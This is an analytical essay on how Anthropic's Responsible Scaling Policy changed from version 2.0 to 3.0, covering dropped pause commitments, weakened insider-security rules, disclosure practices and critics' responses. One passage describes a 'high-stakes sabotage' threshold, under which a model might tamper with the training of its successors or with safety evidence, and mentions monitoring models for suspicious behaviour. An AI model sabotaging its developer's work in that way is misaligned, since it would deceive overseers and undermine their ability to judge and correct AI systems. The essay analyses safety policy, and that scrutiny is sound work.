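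In Anthropic's defence, it had rewritten nearly every page, so a complete list of changes would have been very long, and it introduced the changelog as a description of "the most notable changes". But the changelog mentioned distillation attacks on ASL-2 models and omitted a much more important subject, whether the company could afford to stop. It also fell short of Anthropic's commitment in version 1.0 to note any updates, and of the stricter standard that Anthropic adopted in version 2.0 itself.

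### Version 2.1: new thresholds and a late admission

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research in two. It announced both changes on the policy page and in the changelog.

Adding the CBRN-4 threshold made the policy stricter, even though Anthropic had not yet specified the protections it would require. Splitting the research threshold had mixed effects. In version 2.0, a single threshold covered both AI that could replace an entry-level researcher and AI that could dramatically speed up progress. For either ability, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need stronger security that could stop theft by states. Version 2.1 made ASL-4 security the minimum for AI that could dramatically speed up progress. For AI that could replace an entry-level researcher,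 it kept the ASL-3 requirement and dropped the expectation of stronger security, but Anthropic now promised a written case about models with goals of their own, which it had previously only expected to need.

The policy-page notice described all this as "additional detail on the corresponding Required Safeguards". A reader of the notice would not have learned that Anthropic now expected less security for one of the two abilities.

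Anthropic also wrote in the version 2.1 changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" its commitment to define safety levels in advance. It said that dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels and that the rule would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Even with the promise to describe each threshold's safeguards in advance, this gives less warning than the original rule, which required Anthropic to prepare one level ahead.

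Samin objects that this entry presents the change as new in version 2.1, when Anthropic had made it in version 2.0. He is mostly right. Version 2.1 did remove what was left of the ASL-4 promise, but Anthropic had already dropped the original deadline in October. The notice on the policy page was less open than the changelog. It mentioned the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds but not the commitment it replaced.

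*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) argued that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without first defining ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments whenever it liked, citing the requirement for board approval and consultation with the LTBT.

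After the article appeared, Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy did define the ability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, since Anthropic had added CBRN-4 seven weeks before the release. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered the tests that would give early warning of those abilities, and that the policy did not include them. The wording of version 1.0 supports Lovely's reading. He also corrected his article to note that Anthropic discussed the change in a redline document on its website, though the main version history did not flag it. A determined reader could therefore have learned of the change by May 2025, but someone relying on Anthropic's short notices would have missed it.

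### Version 2.2: the insider exclusion

The third change on Samin's list, which concerns employees who might steal a model, took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections eight days later, on 22 May, according to Greenblatt's 23 May post about the change. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that all its models had run under ASL-2 until then, and that Claude Opus 4 was the first released under the stricter standard.

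In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, it promised to guard only against "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and as basic otherwise. The change therefore excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. It was also easy to miss, because Anthropic made it in a footnote and left "internal employees" on the main list of people the standard guards against.

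Anthropic disclosed the change on the policy page, where it called the revision "minor", and in the changelog, where it gave its reasons. It argued that the main danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. It wrote that the main danger at AI R&D-4 is that a model might sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal it.

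Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic, disputed both the reasons and the word "minor" (Greenblatt, 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get the relevant access, and guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against them while leaving those employees out. He also thought that a stolen model could spread widely, and that one able to automate junior research could help a less careful developer catch up.

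Greenblatt's objection is strongest for AI research, because ASL-3 security has to be good enough until a model reaches the next threshold. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to need protection against states for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. Version 2.1 lowered that to ASL-3, and version 2.2 lowered ASL-3 itself. He found Anthropic's argument more defensible for weapons, and he noted that other companies had made weaker security commitments.

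The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. Greenblatt asked why the company would lower the standard just before the launch if its security already met the old one. He thought Anthropic might have been violating its own policy before the revision. But he also offered innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic had met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep up.

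One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that, as far as they knew, the company was "highly protected" against the groups the standard covers, but added that the judgement was not theirs to make. That comment does not settle whether Anthropic met the old standard before 14 May, and neither do the published policy and notices, because they do not give the date Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections.

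## Which commitments did the February 2026 rewrite remove, and which did it keep?

In version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind its models, and turned its requirement for security against state attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 protections and most of its internal rules, and added publication requirements. It now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

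### Plans and recommendations

Version 2.2 matched each capability threshold with safeguards that Anthropic had to put in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead gives each threshold two entries. One sets out "our plan as a company", and the other contains "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" for what every developer should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low.

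Anthropic wrote that the recommendations would guide its planning and lobbying, but that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued mainly that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on.

Most of the recommendations call for arguments rather than particular safeguards. A developer "should make a strong argument" that some kind of harm will not become significantly more likely, and Anthropic lists measures that the argument would probably need. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would like outside bodies, probably regulators in the end, to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, but until then it mostly judges its own arguments.

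The company plans are less firm than they look. Anthropic introduces them as plans that it would "expect to achieve regardless of what any other company does", but adds in a footnote that this part of the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere and does not contain "separate or additional plans". For automated research, those commitments are mainly in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

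In the table, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. This is best read as a commitment, because "we will maintain" is ordinary language for a promise, and GovAI also counts it as a unilateral commitment. But the footnote casts some doubt on this reading. The closest rule in the rest of the policy is in the section on Risk Reports, the periodic assessments that Anthropic now has to publish. There, Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with its published descriptions "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", and to try hard not to let lasting changes raise the risk significantly. A lawyerly reader could conclude that Anthropic may weaken its ASL-3 protections as long as it reports having done so.

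### The commitments side by side

The table below compares version 3.0 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

| Commitment | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards lag | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations | Removed as a unilateral promise; made conditional on competitors |
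| Deleting a model that Anthropic cannot secure | "we will delete model weights" | No equivalent | Removed |
| Required safeguards for each threshold | Measures that "must be implemented when a model reaches a Capability Threshold" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Turned into recommendations, apart from ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Both ASL-3 standards "are required" | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Kept |
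| Security against state attackers | "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard" | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Turned into a recommendation |
| Written case about models with goals of their own | "we will develop an affirmative case" | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Turned into a recommendation |
| ASL structure | "core to our risk mitigation strategy" | A list of controls for future models is "overly rigid" | Removed for future models; kept as a name for current protections |
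| Testing | Full tests after growth of "4x or more in Effective Compute", or six months of other improvements | "significant effort" to investigate risks, with results every three to six months | Fixed triggers removed; general duty kept |
| Governance | Board approves changes "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust" | Board approves changes "in consultation with the LTBT" | Mostly kept |
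| Reporting of non-compliance | Staff "may anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer" | Staff "will have more than one option" | Kept and strengthened inside the company; weakened in public |
| Telling the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | No equivalent | Removed |

Anthropic can still pause if it wants to. In late November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But outsiders can no longer point to a rule that would require Anthropic to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

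"RAND SL4" is the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. GovAI describes it as protection against states stealing model weights, and equates it with the ASL-4 security standard that Anthropic named in version 2.2 but never specified. The new recommendation is therefore somewhat more specific than the old requirement, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet it.

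### Chemical and biological weapons

Version 3.0 has two thresholds for these weapons. The lower one covers "non-novel" weapons and closely follows CBRN-3, the old threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training. The new threshold also requires that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic itself plans to keep its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content) at least as robust as the ones it first used, controls on which trusted users can have exemptions, and continual checks for jailbreaks. Anthropic reserves the right to change the details but promises to keep its measures at least as robust.

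Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is weaker than its old rule in one respect, the security of model weights. It suggests that developers will probably need "precautions against opportunistic theft" of the weights. In version 2.2, ASL-2 security aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers, and a model at this threshold needed ASL-3. Anthropic also asks developers for a strong argument that theft would not make small groups much more dangerous, and supporting that argument might take more than basic precautions. Even so, Anthropic's own plan is stricter on security than its recommendation for other developers.

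The higher threshold covers "novel" weapons and replaces CBRN-4, which covered state weapons programmes. To meet it in version 3.0, a model must significantly help attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, and the weapons must have the potential for damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The new definition includes more kinds of attacker but requires much greater potential damage.

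Anthropic had expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections for both security and deployment. It now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a CBRN weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. The rewrite recommends security at roughly RAND SL4 but does not include it in Anthropic's plans.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds and dropped its version 2.2 promise to keep assessing whether its models could carry out destructive cyberattacks. GovAI noted that Anthropic didn't explain these changes in the new policy, and guessed that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it worries about.

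### Sabotage by the model itself

The "high-stakes sabotage" threshold is new. A model crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly use that access to make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks the danger will at first be greatest inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe.

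Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent was AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had "mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". In version 3.0, Anthropic promises only to describe the model's abilities and tendencies, Anthropic's monitoring and the overall level of risk. It can now meet its commitment by reporting honestly that the risk is high, which would not have been enough under version 2.2.

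However, the new duty may begin earlier. It applies once a model is plausibly capable of serious sabotage, which is a lower threshold than being able to do all of a junior researcher's work.

Anthropic may have been close to having to write the case that the old policy required. Two weeks before the rewrite, it said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. So Anthropic was voluntarily doing much of the work that the written case involved when it removed the requirement.

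### Automated research

The last threshold covers models that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples, but for now it tests only for AI research. Its working definition, two years of AI progress compressed into one, is essentially the old AI R&D-5 threshold.

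Anthropic plans to do five things at this level:

- fund and complete unconventional research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all its critical AI development work, and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models (a state it calls "eyes on everything")
- assess its models' behaviour and tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
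- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes put together
- publish what it learns in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews

Some of these would take a lot of work, but none requires Anthropic to reach a particular level of security before it trains or uses such a model, which was the main requirement for AI R&D-5 in version 2.2.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. Developers should be able to argue that even users backed by a leading state could not do much more harm by using or stealing the model, that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", could not use it to cause one. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded the insiders with the most access from its ASL-3 security standard. It now recommends protecting against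 them at this higher threshold, but does not commit to doing so itself.

Anthropic expects to continuously meet its recommendations for non-novel weapons and for sabotage, though it offers no guarantee. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, and for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. Novel weapons and automated research are also the two thresholds at which it recommends security at roughly RAND SL4, so Anthropic evidently thinks it may fall short of its own recommendations when the attacker is a state.

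### Safety levels and testing

In Appendix B of version 3.0, Anthropic explains that it still uses the term "AI Safety Level" for protections it has in place, so "ASL-3" remains in the policy. For future models, it prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should cover.

The rewrite made the ASL-3 commitment vaguer. Version 2.2 listed the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, including organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, and set out what Anthropic had to show before it could claim to have met the standard. Anthropic expected meeting it to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Version 3.0 doesn't list the attackers and refers instead to "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic may not have removed any security measures, but an outsider reading only the current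 policy would find it harder to tell if it had.

The testing rules changed in a similar way. Version 2.2 set fixed triggers for full tests, which Anthropic was ideally to finish within about a month. Anthropic also had to test versions of its models without safety training, because that training can hide what a model can do. Version 3.0 has no fixed trigger for tests and does not specify how to conduct them. Instead, Anthropic must present its evaluation results in a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the last report's analysis.

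The new rules extend Risk Reports to models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risk. But Anthropic dropped the burden of proof that had led it to activate ASL-3 protections in 2025. For automated research, a model now crosses the threshold only when "we determine" that it could speed up progress by the specified amount, so doubt about its abilities no longer has to lead to stronger protections, as it once did.

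### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A contains the competitor-contingent commitments. Anthropic calls them "necessarily high-level and limited" and warns that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. There are three:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it does.
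- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then at least match those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and must delay its own highly capable models until it does.
- **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for about the same effort or less. It must then make a "significant effort" to catch up, but it does not necessarily have to delay anything.

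A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it meets the automated research threshold. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but could not dramatically speed up AI research, would not qualify. Anthropic no longer makes any promise to delay such a model, even if every competitor is being careful.

The two promises to delay also leave a large gap. One applies when no competitor is close, and the other when all the close competitors are safe, so neither applies if even one close competitor is careless. They also don't apply if Anthropic cannot tell how close or safe its competitors are, which is likely to be common because AI companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret.

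It is also easier for Anthropic to leave the lead scenario than to enter it. The duty to delay starts only when there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, but a change of opinion is enough to end it, because it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Version 2.2 made an exception for careless competitors, but Anthropic had to keep its safeguards high if it did not know what its competitors were doing. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic carry on without that knowledge.

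Both appendices remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. Its security would stop criminal hackers but not a leading state.

Under version 2.2, the model has crossed the AI R&D-5 threshold, so Anthropic needs at least ASL-4 security. The policy lets it "deploy or store" a model in two cases: if the model is well below the existing thresholds, or if ASL-3 protections are in place and the model is well below the next set of thresholds. This model meets neither condition. Because the policy treats internal use as deployment, Anthropic cannot sell access to the model or let its own researchers use it, and strictly, it cannot keep the weights either.

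The detailed instructions for this kind of shortfall cover only ASL-3, but Anthropic would presumably follow the same steps here. It could look for a temporary measure that was just as secure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it found none, it would delete the weights. In the meantime, it would not train other models that were at least as capable. It could avoid these steps only by invoking the exception for careless competitors or by having its board amend the policy.

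Under version 3.0, the same model leads to a different set of duties:

1. Anthropic continues its security research and the rest of its plan for this threshold. It does not have to reach any particular level of security before using the model.
2. If it uses the model internally for large-scale autonomous research, it has 30 days from recognising this to publish a discussion of how the model changes its last Risk Report. If it releases the model to the public, it must publish a similar discussion when it does so.
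3. In its next Risk Report, it must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the recommended standard. It would have to admit that its security falls short, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If a major part of their case is that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the LTBT must approve it too.
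5. If the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer can criticise the decision but cannot block it.

Whether Anthropic also has to delay the model depends on its competitors:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
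|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none is close | Stop until ASL-4 security is ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those at this level have strong safety measures | Stop until ASL-4 security is ready | Delay until its own efforts match theirs |
| One at this level lacks equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | Stop, unless Anthropic uses the exception to lower its requirements | May continue and must publish its reasons |
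| Too little evidence to tell | Stop until ASL-4 security is ready | May continue and must publish its reasons |

The policies differ least when Anthropic is far ahead or when all its serious competitors are careful. Even with one careless competitor, Anthropic might have carried on under version 2.2 by using the exception. The biggest change is in the last row, where Anthropic had to stop under the old policy and can now carry on.

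### Governance and non-compliance

Anthropic kept most of the rules about how it runs the policy. It still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, has an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. The board still approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Some internal rules became stricter. Anthropic now promises to share complete Risk Reports with all staff with regular clearance, most of whom were previously entitled only to summaries of the equivalent documents. The LTBT also gained the power to approve some Risk Reports, whereas version 2.2 required Anthropic only to inform it of decisions about models.

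Employees also have better ways to report breaches of the policy. Under version 2.2, they reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. They can now also report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. In March 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed policy on non-compliance, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

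However, Anthropic now commits to telling the public less about non-compliance. In version 2.2, it said it "will" periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. In version 3.0, if a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will tell the board and "may provide public notice". Risk Reports partly make up for this because they must describe any noteworthy departure from the safeguards in the previous report, but they don't have to cover other breaches, such as retaliation against an employee.

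Several smaller protections also went:

- Anthropic no longer promises to prepare procedures for pausing training or to run exercises to test them.
- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used to tell the board and the LTBT about a decision to deploy a model before going ahead. They now share their decisions "promptly" after approving a Risk Report.
- Anthropic used to promise to publish a new version of the policy before any changes took effect. It can now publish on the same day.

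The loss of the public warning matters because it was the only thing outsiders could count on if the board amended the pause commitment. They might now get no advance notice of an amendment.

### How Anthropic made the rewrite public

Anthropic published version 3.0 with a blog post on 24 February, the day the policy took effect. Under version 2.2, which was in force until then, it should have published the text beforehand. A few hours' notice might have met the requirement, but it would not have given anyone time to object.

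In the post, Anthropic explained that it was separating its own plans from its advice to the industry, and that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". It acknowledged that the old policy's stricter requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. But the post never uses the word "pause". Anthropic also wrote that under the old policy it "should introduce a new and stricter set of safeguards" for more dangerous models, where version 2.2 had used "must". It concluded that the revision "amplifies what worked about the previous RSP". A reader who knew the old policy well could work out what had been removed, but one new to the subject would probably not have realised that Anthropic had ever promised to stop.

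Anthropic was more direct in the introduction to the policy itself, where it wrote that its previous RSP had committed it to reducing risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, and that it was changing this approach.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, Karnofsky predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". GovAI quotes him as saying that the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally.

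Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. It quoted an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's formal records contain much less detail. The changelog entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, which call the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and direct readers to the blog post. It lists none of the differences that Anthropic had promised to record there. The notice on the policy page mentions the new Roadmaps and Risk Reports but not the pause commitment.

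In May 2026, that page had a redline for every later version but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a list of the old commitments and what had happened to each, which would have been more useful.

*Silent Revision*, a 2026 study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety policies, compared the two versions passage by passage. It counts the end of the unilateral pause as a change that Anthropic announced. It treats the promise to delete weights differently, because Anthropic announced the end of firm unilateral commitments in general without mentioning that one. This distinction seems fair. Anyone following the news could have learned that the pause commitment was gone, but they would have had to compare the documents themselves to discover the loss of the pause exercises, the notice to the US government or the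 regular publication of non-compliance reports.

Some of the missing material may still appear in Anthropic's Frontier compliance framework, a separate document for meeting legal duties such as those under California's SB 53. Version 3.0 leaves out version 2.2's plans for independent security testing, but *Silent Revision* cites the framework's commitment to security controls that are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

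### How GovAI's analysts read the change

GovAI's analysis, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, matches the policy text on the main points. They wrote that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, weakened its promises about future security and stopped specifying the safeguards for successive safety levels. They also stressed that Anthropic was "not lowering any of its existing mitigations". In their view, the rewrite weakened only Anthropic's promises about what it would do as its models became more dangerous.

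The MisAnthropic Statement's clearest insight is that the rewrite changed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if other companies strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They doubted that Anthropic would face the same heavy public criticism for admitting to high risk in a Risk Report as it would have for breaking the old promise. They became more positive after studying the new duties to publish, and concluded that an honest policy was better than commitments the company would not keep. They also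 thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for example by requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

Mowshowitz was much harsher. He wrote that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He also paid less attention than usual to the exact wording of version 3.0 because he saw flexibility as its basic design principle.

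Williams and Freund worried less than other critics about the loss of the pause commitment because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because they believed the exception for careless competitors had always made its commitments conditional. The first reason is a judgement about the company's character, which cannot be checked against the policy text. The second overstates the exception, which did not apply if Anthropic was well ahead, if its competitors were careful, or if it did not know whether either was true.

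## Why did Anthropic stop promising to pause alone, and is the reasoning sound?

Anthropic came to believe that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. It had also found its capability thresholds much harder to measure than it expected. Both are good reasons not to promise a pause under all circumstances, but they are weaker reasons for the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, which lets it continue even when it does not know how careful its competitors are.

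### The argument in six steps

Anthropic explained the change briefly in the introduction to version 3.0 and at more length in its announcement. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with *TIME*. Put together, their argument is:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, not just one.
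2. If one developer pauses and others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace.
3. The developer that pauses falls behind, and loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence others.
4. Nobody can measure dangerous abilities well enough to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, so a pause would probably not persuade governments or competitors to act.
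5. One company cannot quickly build the protections that the highest thresholds call for, so a pause there could last for years.
6. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore force Anthropic to do something that raises the total risk.

"It wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Kaplan told *TIME*, as quoted in CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). He also denied that the company was making a U-turn.

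In 2023, Anthropic hoped its thresholds would solve the problem of acting alone. According to its announcement, when it reached a threshold, it would put its own protections in place and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. Under that plan, governments would be helping by the time a threshold required protections that no single company could manage.

Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar policies. But the evidence never became clear enough to persuade anyone of much more. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory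 trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. Karnofsky calls this situation the "grey zone". He once imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to convince the world, and he now thinks that was a mistake.

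Keeping the promise was also about to get harder. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from states in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

Anthropic's evidence on this point is a little misleading. In the announcement, it quotes RAND's judgement that the SL5 security level is "currently not possible". But the old policy's minimum for AI R&D-5 was roughly SL4, one level lower. SL4 may also have been out of reach in the time available, as Karnofsky believes, but the RAND quotation doesn't show that.

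### When a lone pause helps and when it backfires

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's models have a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and that the models of its only rival, which is less careful, have a 6 in 1,000 chance. The combined risk is about 8 in 1,000.

| What happens | Risk from Anthropic | Risk from the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 2 | 6 | 8 |
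| Anthropic pauses and the rival carries on as before | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Anthropic pauses and the rival speeds up | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic pauses and this alarms the rival or its government into acting | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The rival might speed up because it wins Anthropic's customers and hires its staff. It might also become more dangerous without speeding up, if it had been using Anthropic's safety research.

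Whether a pause lowers total risk depends on how the rival reacts. Anthropic's pause removes 2 chances in 1,000, so it backfires only if the rival's risk rises by more than 2 chances in 1,000, an increase of a third. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that total risk depends on all developers, but that alone isn't enough to decide whether to pause.

The size of Anthropic's own risk also matters. If it were 6 instead of 2, the rival's risk would have to double before the pause did any harm. The old pause commitment applied only when Anthropic's safeguards had fallen behind its models, when its own risk would be unusually high. The case for carrying on is therefore weaker in those situations than for a company whose models were well protected.

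Anthropic's argument is stronger with more rivals. If there are five careless rivals, each with a risk of 6, an average increase of about 7% in their risk would cancel the benefit of the pause.

The table covers only one year. If Anthropic used the pause to finish its safeguards, its models would also be safer afterwards. If it permanently lost its place among the leading companies, the world would also lose whatever good it might have done later.

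### Acting before the problem had arisen

Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and says only that it looks likely enough to prepare for. The claim that the least careful developers would set the pace was therefore a prediction, with no case of a leading company stopping alone and its rivals pulling ahead. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 may eventually provide some evidence, but it is still too recent.

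In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues against waiting until the danger was real to drop the promise, because the old policy was already doing harm. He says staff had to plan for protections they did not expect to achieve, when they could have been working on more useful ones. He also thinks that dropping the promise once a dangerous model was ready would have sent a much worse signal to other developers, and that this point might come soon.

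This is a good defense of the timing, since a company that knows it won't keep a promise should say so early. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its word, thanks it for doing that. But Anthropic could have used the time to write a better exception for careless competitors and left the rest of the commitment alone.

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy was badly designed. He says that neither a rise in current risk nor recent news about regulation prompted the rewrite, and that the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, puts more weight on politics. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Karnofsky acknowledges that colleagues explain the change differently, and he thinks this is because they had different ideas of what the policy was for.

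### Who sets the pace?

Anthropic argues as if other companies set the speed of the race. Critics reply that Anthropic helps set it. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the LessWrong user aysja objected that Karnofsky had hardly considered what Anthropic could do about the race as "a leading player" in it. Another commenter pointed out that whether a company is careful depends on what it does, so a careful developer that speeds up to match a careless one may stop being careful.

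Kaplan's defence, as he told *TIME*, was that it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk". That condition may hold for a company that releases a model its rivals can already match. It is much less plausible for the first company to reach a new level of ability, because its success shows others what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to be "very clearly the frontier". Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to pass one.

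Karnofsky replies that Anthropic's restraint would not slow the rivals he worries about. He thinks it is too optimistic to compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he declined to name, have no wish for a general slowdown and would see another company's pause as an opportunity.

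If he is right, a promise to pause alone would not get those companies to stop. But he hasn't shown that they would become more dangerous than they already are, and in the worked example the pause backfires only if they do. A rival already going as fast as it can has little room to speed up. The more likely harm is that it would gain money and staff, or that everybody would end up using its models.

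Karnofsky also says he doesn't think the race is inevitable, and that Anthropic may be able to make it less likely in ways that depend on the circumstances. Version 3.0 partly allows for this, since Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence of a lead.

### Is Anthropic using its influence?

Anthropic says that a company that drops out of the race loses its influence. This justifies staying in only if the company uses that influence, and several critics think Anthropic has used too little of it.

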